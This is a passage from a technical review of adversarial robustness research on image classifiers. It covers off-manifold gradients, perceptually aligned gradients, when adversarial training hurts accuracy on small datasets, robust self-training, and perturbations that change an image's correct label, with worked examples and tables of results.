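They prove that two remedies reduce the gradient at right angles to the data. One is to start training from smaller random weights. If their standard deviation is 1/(d√2) instead of the usual 1/√d, this part of the gradient is at most 1/√d, or 0.018 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. The other is the penalty on large weights, which shrinks the unused parts of the weights at every step, as in the two-pixel example.

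Melamed and colleagues tested the smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. PGD then needed longer perturbations, both when it was restricted to directions outside the data subspace and when it could move in any direction. Perturbations inside the subspace worked almost as well as before, so the smaller weights reduced only part of the networks' vulnerability.

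Whether the result extends to curved manifolds is an open problem. On a curved manifold, a direction that points off the manifold at one image may run along it at another, so training does change the weights in that direction. The benefit of penalising weights is also disputed. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) suggests that the penalty may make a ReLU classifier less reliable when the data manifold is nearly flat.

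### Directions that help but aren't needed

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object that the weakness found by Melamed and colleagues disappears if training runs to convergence. This is because the useful weights keep growing while the unused ones stay fixed, as in the two-pixel example without the penalty. Haldar and colleagues propose a different weakness that remains at convergence.

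In their model, the data form several clusters, each with one label. The clusters differ mainly within a shared d-dimensional subspace, but each also has a small random offset in all D input dimensions. They prove that a fully trained two-layer network classifies typical inputs correctly with high probability, but that perturbations outside the shared subspace can fool it. As D − d grows, the ℓ∞ size needed to fool the network with such a perturbation shrinks towards zero.

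Because each cluster has its own offset, the offsets help to identify the class, and the classifier learns to use them. But the cluster centres are already far apart inside the shared subspace, so a classifier could ignore the offsets and still be accurate. Removing the weakness therefore need not lower clean accuracy in this model either. In simulations, however, two simple remedies, smaller starting weights and a penalty on large weights, improved robustness only slightly.

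Haldar and colleagues also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension stayed between 29 and 31. The networks became more vulnerable as the resolution rose. This alone is weak evidence, because the same ℓ∞ budget allows a perturbation with five times the Euclidean length at 320 pixels as at 64. Their test on MNIST avoids this problem by limiting the Euclidean length instead. They added a plain grey border to every digit, and the perturbation needed to fool the network still became shorter as the border widened, before levelling off.

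### When the classes separate only with a low-variance direction

Removing weakness to noise-like perturbations can reduce accuracy. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak varies much less, but it distinguishes the birds from the insects in these cases. They call wing length on-manifold and the beak off-manifold. This differs from the usual meaning of off-manifold, since the beak is a real feature of the data and helps with classification.

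This example uses invented numbers to show how much accuracy a classifier would lose by ignoring the beak. Let x₁ be wing length, measured from the midpoint between the two groups. It is spread evenly from −2 to 8 for birds and from −8 to 2 for insects. Let x₂ represent the beak, with a value of 0.1 for birds and −0.1 for insects. A classifier labels an animal a bird when its score is positive, and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2.

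| Score | Clean accuracy | Robust, attacker changes both | Robust, wing length only | Robust, beak only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 80% | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| x₁ + 10x₂ | 90% | 68% | 88% | 70% |
| x₁ + 20x₂ | 100% | 58% | 98% | 60% |
| x₂ | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

From the first row to the third, robust accuracy against the unrestricted attacker falls by one point for each point gained in clean accuracy. No classifier with perfect clean accuracy can exceed 58% robust accuracy against this attacker, because changing the beak value by 0.2 makes many of the birds identical to real insects. Almost all of the drop in robust accuracy comes from the low-variance direction. Against an attacker who can change only wing length, using the beak raises both clean and robust accuracy.

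Whether clean and robust accuracy conflict depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.05, the classifier that uses only the beak is right on every input, with or without an attack. The classifier x₁ + 20x₂ also has perfect clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 89.5%. With this budget, the trade-off is avoidable, and robustness depends on which accurate classifier training produces.

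Haldar and colleagues argue that training tends to stop at a fragile solution. The loss changes sharply with the weights on high-variance features, so gradient descent has to take small steps, which makes progress slow on the weights for low-variance features. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, they prove that the number of steps needed for the low-variance weights grows with (σ₁/σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the high- and low-variance features. If σ₂ is a tenth of σ₁, the bound is 100 times as large as when the two are equal. The loss first falls quickly to about the level that the high-variance features can reach alone, and then falls slowly. When the classes overlap only slightly, training can look finished once this slow phase begins.

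Slow training along low-variance directions could explain why discarding those directions with principal component analysis has not made networks robust in earlier studies. The remaining directions still differ in variance, so training can still be slow along some of them. Adversarial training may help partly because its perturbations spread the training data out in every direction, which gives the low-variance directions more variance and speeds up learning along them.

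Haldar and colleagues report striking experimental support, but the result needs a stronger test. They trained networks on unperturbed images for far longer than usual, and robust accuracy rose while clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 reached about 60% after up to 4,000 passes through the data, compared with the usual 0% after ordinary training. Networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations, didn't improve.

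These networks were attacked only with PGD, which needs usable gradients. After very long training, the loss may be so close to zero that PGD has almost no gradient to follow, and its results can then greatly overstate robustness. One network in *SOAR* (2020) had 89.24% accuracy under PGD but only 2.86% against perturbations made for another network. On average, about two thirds of its gradient values were exactly zero. Without a test such as AutoAttack, the 60% figure isn't good evidence that long training gives robustness with no loss of accuracy.

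### How an attack can follow the classifier and leave the data

Jetley and colleagues found that attacks follow the directions a network uses to classify images, which suggests that removing those directions must lower accuracy. Stutz and colleagues found that attacks leave the manifold of real images almost at right angles, which suggests that classifying real images doesn't require the directions under attack. Both findings can be true of the same network, although they seem to conflict.

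A network's gradient has one part along the manifold and another at right angles to it. The network's output on real images depends mainly on the part along the manifold, while an attack follows the whole gradient. In the two-pixel example, the fragile classifier uses the direction of its weights, (1, 5), to classify images, and the strongest ℓ2 attack follows the same direction. It is 79° from the line on which all real images lie, so the attack leaves the manifold nearly at right angles.

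An attack's angle doesn't show how much accuracy a defence would lose. The strongest ℓ2 attack on the bird classifier x₁ + 20x₂ follows the direction (1, 20), which is 87° from the wing-length axis. In both this example and the two-pixel example, the attack points mainly along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Yet setting the second weight to zero lowers clean accuracy by 20 points in the bird example and doesn't lower it in the two-pixel example.

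None of these papers states this reconciliation, which is inferred from their separate results. The closest published idea is a conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) that adversarial training removes a tilt in the network's decision boundary. The conjecture builds on earlier work, which proposed that ordinary training tilts the boundary along low-variance directions, so that a short step out of the data crosses it. In a test with two narrow clusters of points in two dimensions, an ordinarily trained network classified every test point correctly but had a tilted boundary. Adversarial training straightened it, and a stronger attack during training straightened it more.

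For real networks, retraining gives better evidence than measuring angles. In the frequency experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, removing the high frequencies lowered the networks' accuracy, but retraining recovered most of the loss. Frequencies aren't the same as off-manifold directions, but the result shows that a network can depend heavily on directions it could mostly do without.

### Why robust networks have gradients that look meaningful

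If adversarial training removes mainly the off-manifold part of the gradient, the remaining gradient should look more like a change between real images. Researchers call such gradients *perceptually aligned*. Kim and colleagues found early evidence for this explanation on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used a VAE-GAN to estimate distance from the manifold, and found that adversarial images were closer to it when the attacked network had been adversarially trained.

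Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, developed the idea into a theory. Let f be the network's score for a class, u a small random perturbation and u_off the part of u at right angles to the manifold. They call a network relatively off-manifold robust if the ratio

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

is small. They call its gradient aligned with the manifold if only a small share of the gradient's squared length lies off the manifold:

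‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

where P∇f is the part of the gradient along the manifold.

They prove that the two ratios are equal when the noise is very small. The score then changes by about ∇f·u, and the average square of this change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's component in the directions that the noise can take. The ratio is 25/26, or 96%, for the fragile two-pixel classifier and zero for the classifier with weights (1, 0). The theorem therefore shows that the two ratios describe the same property, but it doesn't explain why a robust network should have it.

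Srinivas and colleagues consider the penalty λ‖∇f‖², which makes a network less sensitive to small changes. The penalty treats all directions alike and splits into one term for the gradient along the manifold and one for the gradient off it. Reducing the gradient along the manifold makes it harder to fit the labels, but reducing it off the manifold doesn't, so training can more easily reduce the off-manifold term. They present this as an argument, not a proof, and it assumes that a network can adjust the two parts independently.

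They also argue that the best possible classifier has aligned gradients. A Bayes-optimal classifier knows the true probability of each class for every input. The gradient of its log-probability for class i is

∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j).

Suppose backgrounds have the same distribution for every class and every object. The background then contributes equally to each term, and because the probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, these contributions cancel. Only the parts of the image that help to tell the classes apart remain. Srinivas and colleagues call the set of variations in these parts the *signal manifold*. Their proof also assumes that each ∇log p(x | j) points along the data manifold.

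That assumption can fail when the classes lie on separate surfaces. In the bird example, the data form two parallel lines, one for each beak value. If a little noise blurs the lines, the best classifier's gradient for an animal with a medium wing length points across the gap, at right angles to both lines. This direction leaves the data but still carries signal. The safe rule is therefore to remove a classifier's response only to directions without signal, which may not include every direction that leaves the data.

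### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including adversarial training and the gradient penalty, and varied the strength of each. They estimated the manifold near each image with an autoencoder, then measured how much the network's output changed when they added random noise along the manifold or off it. To judge the networks' gradients, they compared them with those of a diffusion model, which indicate how to make an image more realistic. The results fell into three regimes.

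| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Gradients | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Larger than on-manifold | Roughly constant | Look like noise | High |
| Bayes-aligned | Smaller than on-manifold | Roughly constant | Most similar to the diffusion model's | Still high |
| Excessive | Falls further | Falls too | Less similar again | Falls steeply |

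With all the training methods, clean accuracy fell steeply when the networks began to lose their response to changes along the manifold. We would expect this if removing the off-manifold response has little effect on accuracy but removing the on-manifold response reduces it substantially. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a network should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, and criticise benchmarks for not distinguishing on-manifold from off-manifold robustness.

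Another experiment used MNIST digits with the letter "A" placed above or below each one, so that the letter gave no information about the label. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This supports the idea that robust training mainly suppresses directions without signal, at least when the signal and the distraction occupy different pixels.

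But the Bayes-aligned regime doesn't show that a network can resist off-manifold attacks without losing accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues gave both kinds of noise the same length, and their estimated manifold had 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 off it. Random noise spread over 2,944 dimensions lines up much less with any one direction than noise spread over 128. If a network responds equally to both kinds of noise, its off-manifold gradient is therefore about 4.8 times as long as its on-manifold gradient. An attacker, who can choose the direction, would still do better off the manifold. The regimes also describe responses to random noise, not accuracy under attack, so we can't infer from them how much clean accuracy a network must lose to withstand attacks at the usual budget of 8/255.

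Kim and colleagues had found a less favourable relationship between gradient quality and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They removed the pixels that a network's gradient marked as most important, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. A large fall means that the gradient had identified useful pixels. They also ran the reverse test, removing the least important pixels. In nearly all their comparisons, the gradients became less informative as the original network's clean accuracy rose, and there was no sign of a range in which gradients improved without a loss of accuracy. Their network was small, with a clean accuracy of only 73.6% after ordinary training, and they didn't measure resemblance to a diffusion model, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

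More recent work builds on the off-manifold explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes to an image because these networks' gradients tend to follow the manifold. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that more robust networks generally have more recognisable gradients, and links this to a greater risk that attackers can reconstruct private training data.

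Even the most robust networks respond strongly to images far from the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that robust accuracy was higher when the images a network confidently assigned to a class spread over fewer dimensions. For the most robust networks, these images still spread over far more dimensions than real ones, and they began to resemble what people recognise only in the few classes with the lowest dimensions. This is a correlation, so reducing the dimension might not by itself make a network robust. But the results suggest that adversarial training leaves much of the off-manifold response in place, and that a network might be able to lose some of it without becoming less accurate on real images.

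## What happens when perturbations target the evidence for the class?

An attacker can weaken the evidence for an image's class without removing it. Darkening a bird in a photograph, for example, makes it harder to recognise, but a person can still tell what kind of bird it is. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) found that when there are few training images, training a network on darkened birds can lower both its clean accuracy (on ordinary images) and its robust accuracy (on darkened ones).

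Perturbations that target the evidence for the class are called directed attacks. In the theoretical analysis, they lie exactly along the signal direction and are too small to change the true class. Nobody knows the exact signal direction for photographs, so the experiments use changes that cover or obscure the object.

### One useful input among a thousand

In the theoretical model, each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and d input values. The first input is yr/2, so r is the distance between the classes. The other d − 1 inputs are random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The attacker can change only the first input, by up to ε, which is less than r/2. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first input is therefore always right, with or without an attack. Clean and robust accuracy don't conflict in this model, unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

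The difficulty is that the classifier has to find the useful input from n training examples, where n is less than d − 1. A linear classifier trained for long enough approaches the maximum-margin solution, which is the weight vector of length 1 that makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible. Adversarial training with a budget of ε_tr moves the first input of every training example towards zero by ε_tr. The result is the maximum-margin solution for the shifted examples:

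w = [r − 2ε_tr, 2γu] / √((r − 2ε_tr)² + 4γ²).

Here u is the direction that best separates the training examples by their noise alone, and γ is the margin it achieves. Neither depends on the training budget. A larger budget only reduces the weight on the first input relative to the weights on the noise.

Clarysse and colleagues' main theorem gives the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy, against an attacker with a budget of ε_te:

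robust error = Φ( −(r/2 − ε_tr)(r/2 − ε_te) / (σγ) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting ε_te to zero gives the clean error. Both errors rise steadily with the training budget, so in this model any amount of adversarial training makes the classifier worse. The theorem also shows that γ is close to σ√((d − 1)/n) with high probability, and uses this to give a lower bound on the increase in robust error.

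The next table shows how large the effect can be when d = 1,000, n = 50, r = 12, σ = 1, the test budget is 4.5 and γ is at its central value of 4.47. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from the paper. The table also shows susceptibility, the share of inputs for which the attack can change the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Clarysse and colleagues use susceptibility to split up the robust error, which is at most the clean error plus the susceptibility.

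| Training budget | Weight on the useful input | Clean error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.80 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.0% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| 4.5 | 0.32 | 2.2% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| 5.5 | 0.11 | 25.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| 5.9 | 0.02 | 44.7% | 7.9% | 48.7% |

Training against the attack that the classifier will face raises its robust error from about 2% to about 31%. The exact figures depend on the training set, but with at least 95% probability, the theorem's bounds on γ put the robust error between 0.2% and 6.2% for ordinary training and between 23% and 35% for adversarial training.

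This happens because 50 examples are too few to show that the noise is useless. In 999 dimensions, 50 random vectors are nearly at right angles, so some direction happens to separate them by label almost perfectly. Here, that direction puts every training example about 4.5 units on the correct side, but a new example's position along it is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In ordinary training, the useful input contributes 6 units, more than the noise. The attack cuts this to 1.5, about a third of what the noise contributes, so the classifier relies on the noise.

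The last row of the table shows why low susceptibility can be misleading. A classifier that almost ignores the useful input is hard to attack through that input, but it is also little better than guessing. Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where susceptibility rose slightly as the training budget grew, then fell sharply while the robust error kept rising.

The direction of the training perturbations makes all the difference here. Suppose the attacker used during training has the same Euclidean budget of 4.5 but may point the perturbation anywhere. The worst perturbation then lowers every margin by exactly 4.5, whichever weight vector of length 1 the classifier uses. The maximum-margin solution doesn't change, and the robust error against the signal-directed attack stays at 2.2%. (This also is a calculation from the model, and it holds for budgets below the classifier's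 margin of about 7.5.)

Adversarial training hurts robust accuracy less with more data. With 200 examples, the formula gives a robust error of about 16% after adversarial training and almost zero after ordinary training. The gap also narrows when data are extremely scarce, because ordinary training then does poorly too. With 10 examples, the robust error is about 41% after adversarial training and 18% after ordinary training.

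### Masks, blur and lighting

Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in image networks. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could place a black 2 × 2 pixel square anywhere in the image. At test time they tried every position, but during training they used the gradient to choose four promising positions and kept the worst of them. The table gives their results for networks trained on 500 images, 50 from each class.

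| Network | Clean error, ordinary → adversarial training | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet-50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG-11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG-16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

Adversarial training reduced all four networks' susceptibility to attacks but increased their clean error by more. On larger subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave lower robust error than standard training. When Clarysse and colleagues searched more mask positions during training on 500 images, robust error rose, although a stronger training attack normally lowers it.

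These differences are modest, and the training images may not explain all of them. Clarysse and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the penalty on large weights separately for each kind of training, and the ordinary networks in the table had a penalty 100 to 300 times as strong as the others. The networks also performed poorly, with a clean error of at least 40% even after ordinary training.

Their experiments with Waterbirds avoid the second problem. This dataset contains pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they needed few new pictures to tell the two kinds apart. One attack made the bird lighter or darker by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and another added motion blur to the bird. Both left the background unchanged.

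With the lighting attack, adversarial training raised the robust error when there were fewer than 200 training pictures and lowered it when there were more. With motion blur, it hurt at 20 pictures but helped at 50. In the conference version of the paper, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found the same reversal across sample sizes where ordinary training had a clean error below 10%. So adversarial training can hurt even when there are enough pictures to learn the task well.

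Stopping training early didn't remove the effect. When each type of training was stopped at its best point on separate validation pictures, the robust error with 20 pictures and the lighting attack was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training.

Ordinary pixel attacks gave a different result. On Waterbirds, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 produced the usual trade-off, raising the clean error but lowering the robust error, even with 20 images. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 also lowered the robust error, but that comparison is not very informative because the ordinary networks already had a robust error of 100%. The ℓ2 result supports the view that the harm comes from attacking the evidence for the class, and not simply from adversarial training on few images.

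A smaller experiment by Clarysse and colleagues shows the cause more directly. They trained linear classifiers on 300 infrared pictures of two hand gestures, using black squares as the attack. The robust error rose with the size of the squares used in training. Displayed as pictures, the weights of the adversarially trained classifiers were stronger in the background, away from the hand. The theory predicts this if covering the hand makes accidental background differences look more useful.

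The theorem doesn't explain why adversarial training eventually helps on images, because it covers only training sets with fewer examples than dimensions. The training probably helps because chance patterns become less reliable as the number of pictures grows. The network then has to learn features of the bird that survive blurring or darkening.

### Correct labels can still mislead

Perturbations can raise the clean error even if they don't weaken the evidence for the class. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show this for linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). They assume that the true function is linear, that the data contain no errors and that every perturbed example keeps its correct value. As in Clarysse and colleagues' model, the true function is perfectly accurate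 and robust, but there are too few examples to identify it.

They assume that when many linear functions fit the training data, training picks the one with the shortest weight vector. This choice can spread correct information over the wrong inputs. The following example uses their three-dimensional set-up with invented numbers.

Let the true weights be (1, 0, 1), and let the training set contain only the example (0, 0, 1), whose correct value is 1. The shortest weight vector that fits it is (0, 0, 1). The attacker may add or subtract the perturbation (1, 1, −1), which never changes the correct value. Adding it to the training example gives (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is also 1. To fit both examples, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the shortest solution gives each of them ½. This brings the first weight closer to its true value of 1 but moves the second away from its true value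 of 0.

Whether the clean error rises depends on how much each input varies in real data. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, with variance 1 for the first and 5 for the second. The mistake in the second weight then adds five times as much to the clean error as an equal mistake in the first.

| Training method | Learned weights | Clean error (mean squared) | Robust error (mean squared) |
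|---|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| Original and perturbed examples | (½, ½, 1) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Robust self-training | (⅚, ⅙, 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The perturbed example makes the model robust but raises its clean error by half. This trade-off arises only because there is too little data. A perturbation in a different direction, such as (1, 0, −1), would have avoided it, because the perturbed example would be (1, 0, 0) and the model would learn the true weights exactly. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a single extra example never raises the clean error if it lies along one of the principal axes of the data (the directions along which the inputs vary independently). The error also doesn't rise if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the training examples span the whole space.

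The last row of the table uses robust self-training, a method from earlier work. An ordinary model first learns from the labelled examples and then predicts labels for a large set of unlabelled ones. A second model trains on both sets, with perturbations. In the linear case, it must fit the labelled examples and keep the same predictions under the attacker's perturbations, but otherwise stay as close as possible to the ordinary model's predictions on typical inputs. The second input varies more than the first across the unlabelled examples, so the method changes the second weight less. Assuming unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the resulting model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's and that its robust error equals its clean error.

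On CIFAR-10, self-training recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images and tested a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
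| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With PGD training, the unlabelled images raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. They also improved the ordinary network, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two networks, when both had the same images, shrank by less, from 7.9 points to 4.6. A shortage of data therefore seems to cause a substantial part of the trade-off on CIFAR-10, though this experiment can't show whether more images would remove the rest.

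Other studies also found that the effect depends on sample size. In simulations for *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), robust training had a higher test error than ordinary training when there were few examples, but eventually a lower one as the number grew. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies attacks that change a linear classifier's prediction without changing the correct label. As the number of examples per dimension grows, the error under these attacks falls faster than the usual robust error, which also counts attacks that change the correct label. These attacks are limited in size but not confined to the signal direction, so the result doesn't test Clarysse and colleagues' theorem.

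Self-training may also need fewer extra images than Raghunathan and colleagues used. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) reports that a well-chosen 20% of the unlabelled images gives nearly the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as all of them. Clarysse and colleagues did not test such remedies against directed attacks, but they doubt the remedies would work, because these attacks weaken every feature that identifies the class.

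### Varying an image within its class

Training on signal-directed perturbations can lower clean accuracy, while on-manifold training often raises it. Both kinds of perturbation may look meaningful to a person, but a signal-directed perturbation shrinks the real difference between the classes without changing the accidental differences, while an on-manifold perturbation that keeps the class, such as shifting or rotating a letter, changes only the accidental details.

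In the formula for the robust error, signal-directed training reduces r/2 − ε_tr, the strength of the signal during training, while varying an example within its class reduces γ, the margin that the noise provides by chance. If each of the 50 examples came with three variants that had the same first input but new noise, the training set would have 200 examples and γ would fall from about 4.5 to 2.2. By the same calculation as before, ordinary training on this larger set would give a robust error below 0.01%, compared with 2.2% on the original 50 examples.

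Every real example in this model has a first input of exactly 6 or −6, so signal-directed perturbations move examples off the data manifold, while the variants with new noise stay on it.

This distinction is less clear with photographs, because a picture of a darkened bird can be plausible. It probably matters more which evidence remains. The lighting attack on Waterbirds weakens the bird but not the background, and with only 20 pictures, some features of the random backgrounds will match the labels by chance.

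Rotating or shifting a whole picture doesn't give the background this advantage. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image, using the worst of ten random choices for each picture. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Training on random rotations and shifts instead gave about the same clean accuracy (95.1%) but lower robust accuracy (67.7%). Adding robust self-training to the worst-of-ten method raised clean accuracy to 95.8% and robust accuracy to 75.1%. These networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with very few pictures.

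Clarysse and colleagues suggest that, when data are scarce, it may be better not to train on perturbations that remove much of the evidence for the class, even if the network will face them later. This would contradict the usual rule of training on the expected attack. The suggestion holds in their linear model, where ordinary training gives the lowest robust error against the signal-directed attack, but they leave the general claim as a hypothesis.

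## When does a perturbation change the right answer?

Clarysse and colleagues' attack darkens a bird but stops while the bird is still recognisable. Going further in the same direction would change the correct label, and a classifier that kept its answer would be wrong. Robust accuracy doesn't count this mistake, because it compares the classifier's answer with the label of the unaltered image. In this section, a "semantic" change is one that makes people give an image a different label.

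*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls a perturbed image an invariance-based adversarial example when the perturbation changes the correct answer but not the model's. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, where only the model's answer changes.

### Digits that change their meaning within the budget

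Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. Their program starts with a test digit, such as an 8, and takes the training images of other digits. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes these images without changing which digits they show, then picks one close to the 8, perhaps a 3.

Under the ℓ∞ rule, the program moves each pixel of the 8 towards the 3 by at most ε. Under the ℓ0 rule, which limits how many pixels change but not by how much, it groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of the clusters. A generative model scores each combination by how much it looks like the new digit. The successful ℓ0 images differ from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

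One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The next table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| As few pixels as possible | Program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
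| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

They then tested several networks on the images that people had relabelled. Binary-ABS in the table below is a robust classifier from earlier work.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.3, original labels | Agreement with people, images changed by 0.3 | Agreement with people, images changed by 0.4 |
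|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 99% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD-trained at 0.3 | 99% | 92% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 77% | 0% | 8% |

The two zeros follow almost directly from the models' robustness. A model that gives the same answer everywhere within 0.3 of a digit can't give the new label to a changed digit within that distance. The main finding is that a perturbation within a commonly used budget can change a digit's correct label. The percentages are rough, since people relabelled only 21 of the program's 100 images at 0.3.

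A valid proof of robustness can guarantee a wrong answer, because a perturbation can change which answer is right. One of the networks comes with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, its answer is correct and no perturbation of up to 0.4 changes it. On the program's 100 images at this budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

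Smaller training budgets also cause some of this harm. Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less often as the budget grew. On digits changed by 0.3 or more, a network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network. Yet its robust accuracy at 0.3 was only 6%. So the network was too invariant to changes well above its training budget, but barely robust to them.

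### Why one budget can't prevent both mistakes

Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct label of the image x. A network trained with a budget below ε\*(x) may still be too sensitive, because a perturbation larger than the budget might change its prediction without changing the correct label. If the budget is above ε\*(x), the network is too invariant, because it learns to keep the same prediction even when the correct label has changed.

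A single budget could prevent both mistakes only if every image of the same class were closer to x than any image of another class. Ordinary distances don't have this property. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. When they added random noise of the same Euclidean length to the original photograph, the noise was barely visible.

They also prove that finding a distance with the required property is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one example of each class would be enough to classify any image, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define such a distance as 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels.

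This argument shows that robustness within a fixed budget can't rule out both mistakes, but not that reducing one must always increase the other. The evidence for the second claim comes from MNIST.

Networks can become too invariant without losing clean accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a model in which one feature, x₁, is +½ or −½ and determines the correct label. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general. But datasets leave out unusual cases, so in them x₂ nearly always matches the label. The number of bright pixels in a digit is a real example of such a feature. It predicts whether a digit is an 8 fairly well in MNIST, but poorly in general.

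Suppose x₂ matches the label in 95% of the data and the attacker's budget is 0.99. The table compares two classifiers, ignoring the small amount of label noise in the original model.

| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, original labels | Correct under the worst perturbation, updated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| x₂ | 95% | 95% | 0% |

The usual benchmark ranks the second classifier far above the first, although the first is always right. If the designer knows that x₂ is irrelevant, they can solve the problem by varying it at random in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

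### Who decides the correct label?

Stutz and colleagues don't count a perturbed input as an adversarial example if the perturbation has made another class more probable, and they object that the attacks in the Tsipras model do this. In their simplest illustration, all examples of one class are at 0 and all examples of the other are at ε. An input moved from 0 to ε becomes a normal member of the other class, which is why no classifier seems able to withstand a perturbation of ε.

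The numbers support the objection. With the values used earlier, the log-odds that an input belongs to class +1 are

2.94x₁ + 0.06S,

where x₁ is the strong feature and S is the sum of the 10,000 weak ones. A typical +1 example has x₁ = 1 and S = 300, so its log-odds are 20.9, or more than a billion to one in favour of +1. The attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.06, which changes S to −300 and the log-odds to −15.1. The odds are now about 3.5 million to one in favour of −1. Lowering each feature by 0.035 would already have been enough to make −1 more probable. With the full budget, the attack changes the most probable class for more than 99% of examples.

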